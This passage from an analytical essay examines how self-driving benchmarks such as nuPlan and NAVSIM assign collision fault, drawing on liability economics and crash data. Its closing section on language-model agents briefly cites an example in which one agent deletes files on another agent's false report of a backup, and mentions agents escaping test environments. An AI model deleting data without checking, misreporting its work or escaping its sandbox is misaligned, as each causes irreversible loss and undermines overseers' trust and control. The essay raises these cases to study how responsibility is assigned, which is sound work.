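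Under the regulation's broader comparison, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that a manufacturer could try to show that its system meets this standard with any suitable measure, including accident statistics. A system might then pass because it has fewer crashes overall, despite failing in some situations that people handle well. Checking individual crashes against a reference driver would expose those failures.

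Defenders of the human standard can reply that it gives regulators a fixed threshold to test against. Everyone can see the values in advance, the code for the Fuzzy Safety Model is public, and a company can't lower its own standard by building a car that reacts slowly. A standard based on the best available machine would change with every new product, so a system that passed one year might fail the next even if its behaviour stayed the same.

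This is a good argument for publishing a reference driver, but a weaker one for giving it human reflexes. A regulator could just as easily publish a model with a half-second delay and revise it every few years. The human standard is also less fixed than it seems, since the two models in Regulation 157 can give different results for the same cut-in. The evidence from near-crashes is a reason not to excuse an agent on the basis of model 1 alone. The Fuzzy Safety Model needs further tests on real crashes before an evaluator can treat its results as showing what a human could have done.

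A higher standard could also cause crashes if developers respond by making cars brake at every slight drift, since following drivers may run into them. The June 2026 rules address this with a duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that ordinary merging and slowing for traffic lights do not count as disruption. An evaluator can check for unnecessary braking by including harmless drifts in the test and recording how often the agent brakes for them.

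Reference drivers are also a poor check on how the agent drove before the emergency. The evaluator usually gives the reference driver the agent's speed and position at the start of the conflict. If the agent was already driving too fast for the traffic around it, the reference driver starts out too fast as well and may also crash, in which case the collision counts as unpreventable. Starting the comparison several seconds earlier would let a careful driver slow down first, but the other cars might then have behaved differently.

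## When the other actors cannot react

When a car replayed from a recording hits the agent under test, the agent may have driven badly, or the crash may have happened only because the replayed car could not brake in response. Driving benchmarks handle this with a fault filter, which excludes collisions that were not the agent's fault. Evaluators could drop the filter once the other actors can react if it only compensates for an unrealistic simulator, but they would still need it if its purpose is to judge how the agent drove.

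### How a recording runs into the agent

A replayed car can hit the agent from behind even if the agent drives only slightly slower than the human it replaces. At a difference of 2 m/s, a gap of 15 m closes in 7.5 seconds. *TreeIRL* (2025), which tested a planner in nuPlan, mentions "improbable rear collisions" of this kind. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that replay produced many collisions when the tested car departed from the recording, and that simulated drivers trained on real traffic had far fewer.

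Driving faster than the recorded human causes a different problem. After ten seconds at an extra 2 m/s, the agent is 20 m further along the road. If another driver changed lanes 44 m ahead of the human, the replayed car changes lanes only 24 m ahead of the agent, as in the wide-gap cut-in.

In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Nuro use the term "pose divergence" for this mismatch between the agent's position and that of the recorded car. They describe a test vehicle that has right of way until its safety driver takes over and lets another car go first. In the replay, the software keeps its right of way but the other car still pulls out in front of it, so the other driver wrongly appears to have failed to yield.

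### The nuPlan rule

nuPlan takes its scenes from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities, and each test lasts 15 seconds. Its fault filter looks at how the vehicles were placed and moving when they touched. According to Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, it charges the agent in three cases:

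- The agent hits something stationary.
- The agent's front hits something that is moving.
- The agent's side makes contact while the agent is in an intersection or in more than one lane.

The agent pays nothing if another vehicle hits it from behind or runs into it while it is standing still. The result enters the score as a multiplier:

scenario score = product of the multipliers × weighted average of the other measures

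The collision multiplier is 0 if the filter attributes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist to the agent. It is 0.5 for hitting one object, such as a traffic cone, and 0 for hitting several. Other multipliers penalize leaving the road, driving into oncoming traffic and making too little progress. The weighted average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

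Suppose an agent makes 90% of the human driver's progress and does everything else perfectly. Its score is (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2)/16 = 0.97. Hitting a cone reduces that to 0.48, and hitting a car reduces it to 0.

Researchers have given two reasons for the filter. Dauner and colleagues explain that it leaves out other collisions because the surrounding road users are "primarily non-reactive". On this account, the filter corrects for a limitation of the simulation. nuPlan's developers base it on a judgement about responsibility. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) write that they penalize a planner only when it "could be responsible" for the collision.

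nuPlan's second test mode, in which rule-based cars brake for a vehicle ahead, helps to separate the two reasons. Karnchanachari and colleagues say this reduces "false collisions", yet the benchmark applies the same filter in both modes. The repair still has some purpose, because pedestrians and cyclists continue to replay their recordings. Karnchanachari and colleagues left them that way because they often behave uncooperatively and are hard to model. For collisions with cars that can brake, however, the filter now works mainly as a judgement of fault.

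### How NAVSIM inherited the rule

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for systems that drive from camera images and other sensor data. The agent sees one real scene and commits to a four-second plan, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. NAVSIM holds the agent responsible in the same three cases as nuPlan and uses the same multipliers of 0 and 0.5. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* justifies this on the grounds that the other road users do not respond when the agent departs from what the human driver did.

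Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that NAVSIM gives little importance to what is behind the car because the rule ignores collisions from behind. In their tests, a system with only a wide front view scored 83.8 out of 100, while two systems with eight cameras covering every direction scored 83.4 and 84.0. The researchers suspect that the filter made the extra cameras less useful, but the scores alone cannot confirm this because the systems also differed in design. A developer who trusted the scores might still conclude that a car hardly needs to see behind it.

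In 2024, 143 teams entered the NAVSIM competition, so the rule has probably influenced many designs. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system, also includes a measure of at-fault collisions. The NAVSIM developers said they hoped to improve the fault logic.

### Charging the agent for another driver's cut-in

In both versions of the cut-in, the agent's front hits a moving car, so the agent is at fault under the nuPlan rule and scores 0. The size of the gap and the other driver's failure to look don't affect the score. An agent that braked as hard as it could in the narrow-gap version and touched the other car at walking pace would also score 0. Under the original version of RSS, the agent would not have been at fault in either case.

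A more reckless cut-in can reduce the agent's penalty. If the other car had moved over so late that it hit the agent's side, an agent that kept to its lane would have received no penalty. If the agent had swerved partly into the next lane to escape, the same contact would have counted against it.

The rule can also hold an agent at fault for hitting a vehicle it had no chance to see in time. A recording contains only what the human-driven car's sensors detected. If the agent takes a slightly different path, a vehicle that should have been visible for some time may be missing from the simulation until the original car detected it. In discussing their own planner, Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles can suddenly appear right in front of the agent, which then hits them. The planner had at-fault collisions in about 2% of scenarios, but they do not say how many had this cause.

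The same recorded human driving can receive different verdicts depending on how the simulator moves the other cars. *CaRL* (2025) reports scores for the original human drive replayed in nuPlan's scenes. It scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions when the other traffic was also replayed, but 85.6 with nuPlan's reactive cars. The score fell because the reactive cars were no longer where they had been in the recording, and the recorded driver could not adjust to them. The filter could not detect that the car under test was now the one unable to react.

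### Needless braking that costs almost nothing

Ignoring every collision from behind creates the opposite error and opens the loophole in Koopman's thought experiment about robotaxis that brake abruptly. If an agent brakes hard for no reason, gets hit from behind and still makes 90% of the human's progress, it loses only the comfort points for braking, and its score is (5 + 4.5 + 4)/16 = 0.84.

In the same event, Roy-Singh and colleagues call the car that brakes for no reason the "initiator", because it did something surprising, and the following driver the "responder". They use these labels only to decide whose reaction to model, not to assign legal fault. This classification keeps the event in their analysis, whereas the nuPlan filter would remove it.

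The filter can also miss dangerous lane changes. With the roles in the running example reversed, the agent under test travels at 20 m/s and cuts in ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. The table shows what happens if the following car brakes at 7.5 m/s² and any contact comes from behind.

| Following car | Wide gap (24 m) | Narrow gap (18 m) | Agent's collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays its recording at constant speed | Crash at 10 m/s | Crash at 10 m/s | None |
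| Brakes at once | No crash | No crash | None |
| Brakes after 1.5 s | No crash | Crash at 7.4 m/s | None |

The time-to-collision measure also misses the manoeuvre, because it ignores vehicles behind the agent. Making the following car more realistic changes how often it crashes, but the agent is not penalised for cutting in as long as the filter stays in place.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) partly closes this gap. Its benchmark uses nuPlan's categories but also holds the agent responsible for contact from behind while it is changing lanes, and for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. The rule for pedestrians and cyclists is harsh in a simulator where they still follow recordings, since a replayed cyclist may ride into an agent that has slowed down.

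### More realistic traffic, conflicting results

Two groups have replaced nuPlan's rule-based cars with actors trained on real traffic. In October 2025, Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, a model that predicts each vehicle's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Every half second, it updates the path of every simulated vehicle based on the current scene. They compared 14 sets of results, including one from the recorded human drive, on 1,090 ordinary scenarios and 280 harder ones.

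When SMART replaced the rule-based cars on the ordinary scenarios, planners that had learned by imitating humans lost an average of about 5 points out of 100, and planners based on fixed rules lost 2. On the harder set, the rule-based planners lost more, with an average drop of about 4.5 points compared with about 3 for the imitation planners. CaRL, a planner that learned by trial and error in simulation, had tied with the rule-based PDM-Closed on the ordinary scenarios before the switch. With SMART, it led by 90 to 89 on those scenarios and by 82 to 74 on the harder set.

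*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, November 2025) used a different learned model and let only some of the surrounding vehicles react. It ranked them by their distance from the agent and by differences in speed and direction. The highest-ranked vehicles reacted, and the rest replayed their recordings. The table compares the two studies' scores on the harder set, with a range where their measurements differed slightly.

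| System | Rule-based cars | SMART | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (fixed rules) | 75–76 | 74 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68–69 | 63 | 76 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59–60 | 58 | 73 |

The studies' scores agree when the other cars are rule-based but differ on which planner does better in more realistic traffic. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points with SMART but loses by about 8 in nuPlan-R. Both papers present their traffic as closer to reality, so an evaluator can't trust a new ranking just because the actors are called realistic.

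One possible reason is that nuPlan-R still behaves much like a replay. In its ordinary scenarios, the recorded human drive scored 94, PDM-Closed 91, Diffusion Planner 88 and PlanTF 85. Hagedorn and colleagues list replay scores of 94, 93, 90 and 85 for the same four. The scenarios differed, so the match is only suggestive. But if most vehicles replay their recordings, a planner that imitates the recorded human will fit in better than one that drives differently.

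Both studies kept nuPlan's fault filter, so their scores cannot show how many collisions from behind remain when the following cars can brake. An evaluator would need to know that number before removing the filter.

Other tests confirm that the choice of traffic model matters. *AutoWorld* (2026) had the same rule-based planner drive among two kinds of learned actors. The planner's collision rate was 34.5% with Nexus, the design on which nuPlan-R's actors are based, and 10.5% with AutoWorld's own actors. *ReactSim-Bench* found that the models that copied recorded traffic most closely did not always react best when the tested car did something new. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that this is hard to fix because several models can fit the recordings equally well but disagree about how the same drivers would have responded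 in situations that were not recorded.

This is also the best argument for keeping replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive actors for training but replay for testing, because the results of a reactive test depend on both the agent's performance and the accuracy of the traffic model. Replay gives every agent the same traffic, and its faults are at least easy to understand. An evaluator can limit the uncertainty by reporting results separately for each kind of traffic, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does for replayed, rule-based and SMART cars.

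### Estimating how a human would have reacted

The Nuro method starts with a conflict found in a replay and, without simulating all the traffic, estimates how likely a human in the other vehicle would have been to avoid the crash.

Roy-Singh and colleagues identify who started the conflict and when the other driver could have noticed it. They then simulate that driver many times with different reaction times and braking strengths, based on data about attentive people. They record whether each simulation ends in a crash and how severe it is, and weight these results by their probability. A conflict with a 20% chance of a crash counts as 0.2 of a collision, and the evaluator can add these fractions across a whole test.

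In one replay, Nuro's software turned right into a road where traffic had been waiting for a school bus. It stopped after entering the lane, although it could have completed the turn. The replayed car behind did not react. The method estimated that 91.5% of human drivers would have avoided the crash and that the other 8.5% would have crashed severely enough to injure someone.

Counting every harm would attribute one collision to the agent, although most drivers would have stopped. The nuPlan filter would attribute none, because the agent was stationary. The Nuro method gives 0.085, which keeps the evidence of a driving mistake without treating the recording as a real driver.

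To check the method, the researchers reconstructed 82 conflicts from recordings of volunteers' everyday driving. Seventeen had ended in a crash. The method predicted 17.15 collisions in total, compared with 34 when nobody was assumed to react. It predicted 12.6 collisions in the scenes that had ended in a crash and 4.6 in those that had not, so the total was more accurate than the predictions for the two groups. In a second set of scenes, from dashboard cameras, it predicted 79 collisions when there had been 131. The researchers attribute this underestimate to the unusually high proportion of crashes in that set.

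The study also left out conflicts in which another car hit the volunteer's car from behind, because nobody would expect the volunteer to take evasive action. This makes it a weaker test of how drivers behind a braking agent react. Nuro was also evaluating its own software, so an independent check on rear-end conflicts would be valuable.

### Traffic that always gives way

Other actors that react too well can hide bad driving. In the reversed cut-in, a following car that brakes at once avoids both crashes, so even counting every collision would not reveal the bad driving. Hagedorn and colleagues found signs of this in nuPlan, where the rule-based cars leave large gaps and yield early. When SMART controlled the other cars instead, the learned planners' results for at-fault collisions and time to collision were among those that worsened most.

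An agent can also overfit to one kind of driver. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a planner in traffic where copies of itself drove all the other cars. It had almost no at-fault collisions there, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among rule-based cars, and longer training did not close the gap. A developer who tested it only with the actors it had trained with would have concluded that it almost never causes collisions.

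Cautious traffic can, however, be harder for the agent than aggressive traffic. In 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions, Distelzweig and colleagues found that PDM-Closed scored 34 among aggressive drivers and only 17 among cautious ones. The cautious drivers hesitated and blocked its way, and a planner that doesn't reach its goal scores 0. An overall score can therefore fall in yielding traffic even if that traffic hides risky driving, so evaluators should check collisions separately.

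If the simulated actors react as people would, there is less need for the fault filter to correct for actors that cannot react. Evaluators still need to judge the agent's conduct, because a realistic simulation includes drivers who look away and hit a car that has stopped properly at a red light. The point of contact is a poor substitute for examining what the agent did and whether it had a reason, which RSS and reference drivers are meant to assess.

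If the evaluation varied the other driver's reactions, the reversed cut-in would also count against the agent. If 60% of drivers took longer to react than the 1.1 seconds that the narrow gap allows, and 10% took longer than the 1.7 seconds that the wide gap allows, the agent's lane change would count as 0.6 of a collision when the gap is narrow and 0.1 when it is wide.

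## How far the agent must allow for others' carelessness

Suppose a driver cuts in without looking, and the agent under test could still have braked in time but didn't. If the evaluator uses a fault filter that drops every case in which another driver was careless, the agent loses no marks. It can lose marks if the evaluator instead applies last clear chance, the evasive duty in RSS, or a comparison with a reference driver who would have avoided the crash. Economists have asked a similar question about which liability rule makes people take the right amount of care when others may be careless.

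### Accidents that either driver can make less likely

In the economic model of accidents, each party chooses how much care to take. Care costs something but makes an accident less likely. The best outcome minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* credits John Brown with the first formal model of this kind, published in 1973. Steven Shavell, William Landes and Richard Posner later developed the theory.

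Suppose a crash causes a loss of 100, and taking care costs each driver 2.

| Who takes care | Probability of a crash | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither driver | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One driver | 4% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Both drivers | 1% | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The total is lowest when both take care. The agent's care is worth more when the other driver is careless, because it then reduces the total from 10 to 6, rather than from 6 to 5.

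The other party's carelessness doesn't always make the agent's care more valuable. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example in which care costs an injurer 3 and reduces the expected loss by 5 if the victim is careless and by 6 if the victim is careful. Care is still worth its cost in both cases.

If the other driver is always careless and the evaluator drops every such case, the agent's penalty is zero whether or not it takes care. A developer who trains the agent on this score therefore has no reason to spend 2 on care, and the total cost stays at 10 instead of falling to 6.

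### A rule that needs both sides to respond

Contributory negligence works much like this filter, since a careless victim recovers nothing from a careless injurer. Yet Shavell shows that the rule can lead both parties to take care. In the example above, suppose the other driver is the one who would be hurt. That driver would bear the loss if careless, and so takes care. The agent then can't rely on the other driver's carelessness to escape liability. It would face an expected payment of 4 if careless, so it spends 2 on care. With both drivers taking care, the total cost is 5.

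The order in which the parties act also matters. In the cut-in example, the other driver acts first and the agent responds. *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (Shavell, 1982) found that liability rules produce the best behaviour if they lead the second party to act well only when the first has done so. The first party then has a reason to be careful, because it can't count on the second to make up for its mistakes. This result can fail in an extension of the model.

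Both arguments assume that the other party responds to the rule for dividing blame. A scripted car will cut in just as carelessly whatever the rule is, so excusing the agent removes its incentive to take care without giving anyone else a reason to drive better.

That leaves little case for sharing blame. Percentages of fault can still help predict what a company might have to pay in court, but they are a poor guide to whether the agent should have acted.

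The case for sharing responsibility is stronger when the other actors are also learning. In Shavell's model, victims have no reason to take care if injurers always compensate them in full. Similarly, if an evaluator penalizes only the agent under test, other agents that train alongside it may learn to rely on it to give way. Each learning agent therefore needs a penalty for its own carelessness.

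### How much of the loss to charge

The size of the penalty also affects whether the agent takes care. The table shows the agent's expected penalty plus its burden of taking care under four scoring rules. The fault filter drops a case if the other driver was careless or the agent was careful. Under comparative fault, a careful agent gets no penalty, and a careless one is penalized for 30% of the loss if the other driver was also careless and for the whole loss otherwise.

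| Scoring rule | Careless other driver: agent takes no care / care | Careful other driver: agent takes no care / care |
|---|---|---|
| Fault filter | 0 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Comparative fault | 3 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Half of every loss | 5 / 4 | 2 / 2.5 |
| Whole of every loss | 10 / 6 | 4 / 3 |

Comparative fault gives the agent a reason to take care in both cases. But if its share were below 20% when both drivers were careless, its expected penalty would be less than 2 and it would do better by being careless. Charging half of every loss, as equal division does in a two-car crash, gives the agent no reason to take care when the other driver is careful. The agent then does 0.5 better by taking no care, because it bears the full burden of care but gets only half the benefit.

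Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, finds the same problem in crashes between two self-driving cars. If each owner loses $25,000, the crash costs society $50,000. Making each owner compensate the other changes nothing, because the payments cancel out and each still bears $25,000. Shavell proposes that each owner also pay $25,000 to the state, so that each bears the full $50,000.

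An evaluator can easily penalize each agent for the whole loss, because penalties in a score don't have to add up to the loss. In training, this gives each learning agent the right incentive. The agent will still be penalized for some crashes it could not have prevented, but those penalties are the same whatever it does, so they don't change which action is best.

Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, argues that negligence rules give both parties efficient incentives only under unrealistically ideal conditions. He would divide liability according to how much each party's actions raised the chance of the accident. If both drivers in the example are careless, either could cut the probability from 10% to 4% by taking care, which suggests equal shares. Under this approach, the agent would still share responsibility even if the other driver was also careless.

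Holding an actor responsible for every loss has another advantage over judging its conduct. Shavell points out that courts can't easily find out how often a driver checks the mirror, so negligence law gives drivers little reason to check it more often, whereas having to pay for every accident does give them a reason. An evaluator who writes a standard of care has the same difficulty with any precaution the standard leaves out.

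### When to expect carelessness

The agent can react to a cut-in it has seen, but it may also have to prepare for one that hasn't happened yet. Courts disagree about how far people must prepare for others' carelessness. Cirace (1992), in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, quotes Posner, then a federal judge, as ruling in 1987 that careless people can't raise the standard of care for those they meet. But in 1989 a Louisiana court held that a reasonable person must realize that some people will be negligent and can't rely on others' care when the danger is obvious.

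Cirace traces the economists' view to the assumptions that everyone knows what care the law requires and that everyone acts at the same time. Neither assumption holds when one car cuts in front of another. If another driver cuts in, the agent acts second and can see that the driver has been careless, so it has no basis for assuming otherwise. If the agent cuts in, it acts first and should allow for a following driver who reacts slowly.

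Cirace argues that when drivers can't tell who will be careless, taking more than ordinary care can be efficient if the burden is small. Suppose that hanging back from a car in the next lane imposes a burden of 0.5 and reduces the expected loss by 6 if that driver is careless, but makes no difference to the loss otherwise. Hanging back is then worthwhile if more than 1 driver in 12 is careless. An evaluator can apply this test only if the simulation includes both careful and careless drivers in realistic proportions.

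An agent can also take too much care. In another of Shavell's examples, the expected loss is 15 without any care. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the loss to 10, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and reduces the loss to 8, but the total rises to 14. An agent penalized for harm but not for delays or needless braking would choose high care.

Some evidence suggests that training against careless drivers can make ordinary driving worse. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, altered real traffic scenes until another car collided with a simple rule-based planner. When they adjusted the planner's settings to cope with these scenes, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in the altered scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary traffic. They then gave it separate settings for dangerous situations and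 trained a program to decide when to use them. With this change, the collision rates were 54.3% in the altered scenes and 4.6% in ordinary traffic, so most of the improvement was possible without more collisions in ordinary traffic.

### What 736 crashes show about shifting blame

Crash data can help show whether automated vehicles avoid blame at other drivers' expense. *Rise of the machines* (July 2026) examined reports that operators filed between July 2021 and December 2024. It excluded duplicates, incidents off public roads and minor events such as driving over debris. This left 736 crashes of vehicles designed to drive without human supervision, though some had a human supervisor at the time.

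The researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these crashes to the police. The automated vehicle was or may have been the primary contributor to 23 of them (14%).

A low share of at-fault crashes doesn't rule out blame-shifting. In Koopman's thought experiment, the robotaxis are never at fault but have twice as many crashes as human drivers. The study's crash rates are better evidence, but it could calculate them only for Waymo because other companies don't publish enough mileage data.

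| Crashes per million miles | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Was hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

Over 50 million miles, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, while Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind in 2. At human rates, there would have been about 22 crashes of each kind. The imbalance, which could look like blame-shifting, arose because Waymo's cars so rarely hit anyone from behind, not because they were hit more often than human-driven cars.

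The 40% reduction is uncertain because there were only 13 crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no difference. But the data are hard to reconcile with a large increase, such as other drivers hitting Waymo's cars twice as often.

A rough calculation suggests that Waymo also avoids some crashes that others cause. The researchers judged that Waymo's cars were not the primary contributor in 54 of their 64 driverless crashes, or about 1.1 per million miles. If every crash between human-driven vehicles had exactly one primary contributor, human drivers would be in at least 1.8 crashes per million miles caused mainly by someone else. This assumption is crude because both drivers often contribute, and the researchers did not judge who was the primary contributor in human crashes.

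The study can't show whether Waymo's cars could have avoided those 54 crashes. A car may contribute less than the other driver and still miss an easy chance to brake. The judgments also depend on the companies' own accounts, nearly all of which contained redactions. Differences between streets could also explain part of the result. The researchers excluded freeways, but 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

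The insurance study that Waymo cites helps check whether the company only shifted blame. If it had, claims against it would have been lower than for human drivers, but its total crash rate would not. Both were lower. Still, if the insurer paid nothing for a crash that another driver caused but the robotaxi could have prevented, the claims data would not include it.

The insurance institute's coding gives some evidence of who started a conflict, which crash rates and claims do not show. Among 53 front-to-rear crashes, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 3 but was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 7. In at least 4 crashes, therefore, it may have been mainly responsible even though it was the one struck.

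A crash in Phoenix shows why it can be hard to judge how far an agent must allow for others' carelessness. According to Understanding AI, a Waymo braked suddenly for a cat, and several cars behind ran into the Waymo and each other. The cat started the conflict, the Waymo's braking endangered the drivers behind, and those drivers failed to stop. The crash report didn't show whether the Waymo could have detected the cat sooner and braked more gently.

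### Scoring the Cruise crash in stages

In the 2023 Cruise crash, a human-driven car threw a woman into the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi then dragged her while pulling over. A filter that drops every event started by another driver would remove the dragging from the robotaxi's score. Holding the robotaxi responsible for the whole event would include injuries from the first impact, which it did not cause. Scoring each stage of the crash separately avoids both errors.

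| Stage | What the robotaxi could have done | What to charge |
|---|---|---|
| Another car hits the woman | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| She lands in the robotaxi's path | Brake or steer | Any extra injury that a reference driver would have prevented |
| The robotaxi pulls over with her underneath | Stay where it was | The extra injury from the dragging |

Suppose the total injury is 100, with 60 caused by the first impact, 10 by the second and 30 by the dragging. If no careful driver could have avoided the second impact, the staged score is 30. The filter would give 0, and dividing the injury equally between the two vehicles would give 50.

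The first driver's carelessness was still a but-for cause of the dragging, so that driver may share responsibility for it. But by then the robotaxi had another decision to make, and staying still would have prevented the extra injury with almost no downside. If it failed to detect the woman underneath, the evaluator has to decide whether it should have detected her, as with any other failure of perception.

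It makes sense to begin a new stage wherever the agent has a new choice and information that should change what it does. Each stage should add only the extra harm from that choice, so that dividing an event into more stages doesn't count the same injury twice. Injuries are hard to separate after a real crash. The insurance institute's researchers say only that the dragging "likely further injured" the woman. In a simulation, the evaluator can rerun the event with the car staying still and compare the results.

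### Tests that keep only avoidable collisions

Another approach is to check whether a collision is avoidable before using a situation as a test. The evaluator discards situations with no escape and counts every remaining collision against the agent, even if the other driver was careless, and therefore needs no fault filter. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) was an early effort to compare situations by whether a car could escape through a narrow path or a quick reaction.

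After Rempe and colleagues create a collision, they keep the other cars on their paths and search for a path that would let the tested car avoid them. They discard the scene if the search fails. The search found such a path in 82% of collisions when the tested car replayed a recording and in 87% when a rule-based planner drove it.

Collisions from behind were the least likely to be avoidable, often because the following driver was negligent. But the rule-based planner also couldn't avoid many of them because it couldn't change lanes. Excluding all collisions from behind as the other driver's fault would have hidden this weakness.

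A search for an escape route that uses the attacker's whole path may find one that starts to avoid the danger before anyone could have seen it, making the escape look easier than it was. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by keeping the tested car on its original path until the attack begins, and only then letting it respond to the attacker. They also fix the attacker's path before working out the response, so the attacker can't adjust to the escape.

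The share of collisions judged avoidable can vary widely with the methods used to generate and judge them. Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of generating collisions, using the Fuzzy Safety Model as their main reference driver. This driver would have avoided 7.3% of the collisions generated with Rempe and colleagues' method, 44.8% of those from another method, SafeSim, and 88.7% of those from Xiao and colleagues' own method. Rempe and colleagues had reported 82–87% for their method. The gap is partly because the reference driver can only brake along a fixed path, while their search could also steer. The two studies also tested different planners, so the figures are not directly comparable.

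Limiting the reference driver to braking makes collisions on some types of road look less avoidable than they are. When Xiao and colleagues moved their tests to German roundabouts, the share of collisions judged avoidable fell from 88.7% to 57.5%. They suggest that a driver who can't steer has fewer ways to resolve conflicts there. An evaluator who discarded the 42.5% judged unavoidable might lose many fair tests.

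*SaFeR* (2026) uses another driving program as the reference for whether a collision is avoidable. The tested car first replays a recording, to test whether the attacker creates a collision. A planner that can react then takes over, to test whether the collision can be avoided. This method is easy to apply to many kinds of road, but the result depends on the planner's skill. A weak planner would make avoidable collisions look unavoidable, and an exceptionally quick one would count collisions that no human could prevent as avoidable.

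Simple distance checks can badly misjudge whether a collision was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 m of room to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. At 30 m/s, its formula requires about 71 m of clear road.

Suppose there is no room to the side in the running example, and the other car blocks the lane as soon as the agent can perceive the cut-in. With the wide gap, contact comes 2.4 seconds later, so the check starts when the other car is only 20 m ahead. The collision counts as unavoidable, although gentle braking would have prevented it. With the narrow gap, contact comes after 1.8 seconds, so the check starts 0.2 seconds before the cut-in, when the road is still clear, and this harder case counts as avoidable. The check ignores the other car's forward speed and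 counts room the agent had before there was any danger.

Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that their check is only weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable fault. The check classified 40% of their collisions as avoidable under one way of setting the tested car's speed and 80% under another.

Excluding unavoidable crashes from an evaluation discards useful information, even if the check that identifies them is good. An agent that brakes hard in an unavoidable crash may cause much less injury than one that does nothing. An evaluator can instead keep these runs in a separate group and score them by the severity of the impact.

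## Applying the rules to groups of language-model agents

Many rules for scoring a driver depend on conditions specific to roads. RSS assumes lanes and brakes, reference drivers are based on measurements of human reactions, and physics determines how much room a car needs to stop. Language-model agents affect one another mainly through messages, shared files and tools, and there is no accepted rule for how far one agent may rely on what another tells it.

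### Duties, comparisons and reruns

In the backup example, the agent under test deleted files because another agent falsely reported that it had saved copies. This was careless only if the agent under test had a duty to check. An evaluator could define that duty by cost, as negligence law does. If 1 report in 100 is false and the files are worth $10,000, a check that always catches a false report prevents an expected loss of $100, so it is worth making if it costs less than that.

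Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more general duty after recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. An agent that can refuse a message is responsible for accepting and acting on it, and its owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. Under this principle, the agent under test can't excuse the deletion by pointing to the false report. The other agent remains responsible for sending the report, but the principle does not determine how to divide the loss between them. An evaluator who held only the last agent to act responsible would repeat the main defect of last clear chance.

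For some tasks, evaluators can compare an agent's conduct with what a competent person would do. A competent system administrator, for example, would probably confirm that a backup existed before deleting the only other copy. It is harder to say what a competent person would do as one of several hundred workers who exchange thousands of messages an hour. Evaluators can instead use a second AI system as the reference, but the standard then depends on which system they pick.

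An evaluator can restore the files and messages to an earlier point, change one message and run the same agents again. This is a large advantage over evaluating traffic, where the evaluator has to guess how a human driver would have reacted. Language models can respond differently each time, so the evaluator has to repeat both versions. If the agent deletes the files in 80 of 100 runs with the false report and in 5 of 100 runs without it, the report raises the chance of a loss by 75 percentage points.

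### Naming the agent and the step that went wrong

Developers already use a related idea to find out why a team of agents failed at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Language models then tried to identify both from the log. At best, they named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

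Language models have improved greatly since then, but high scores also depend on accurate labels. If a label blames an agent for a failure that the testing software caused, a program that correctly identifies the cause will lose marks.

Even a perfect score on this task would not establish who was responsible for a harm. In the backup example, the earliest decisive step is the false report, so the benchmark's definition attributes the whole failure to the other agent, even though the agent under test could have prevented the loss by checking. Burgess's principle instead places responsibility on the agent that accepted the report.

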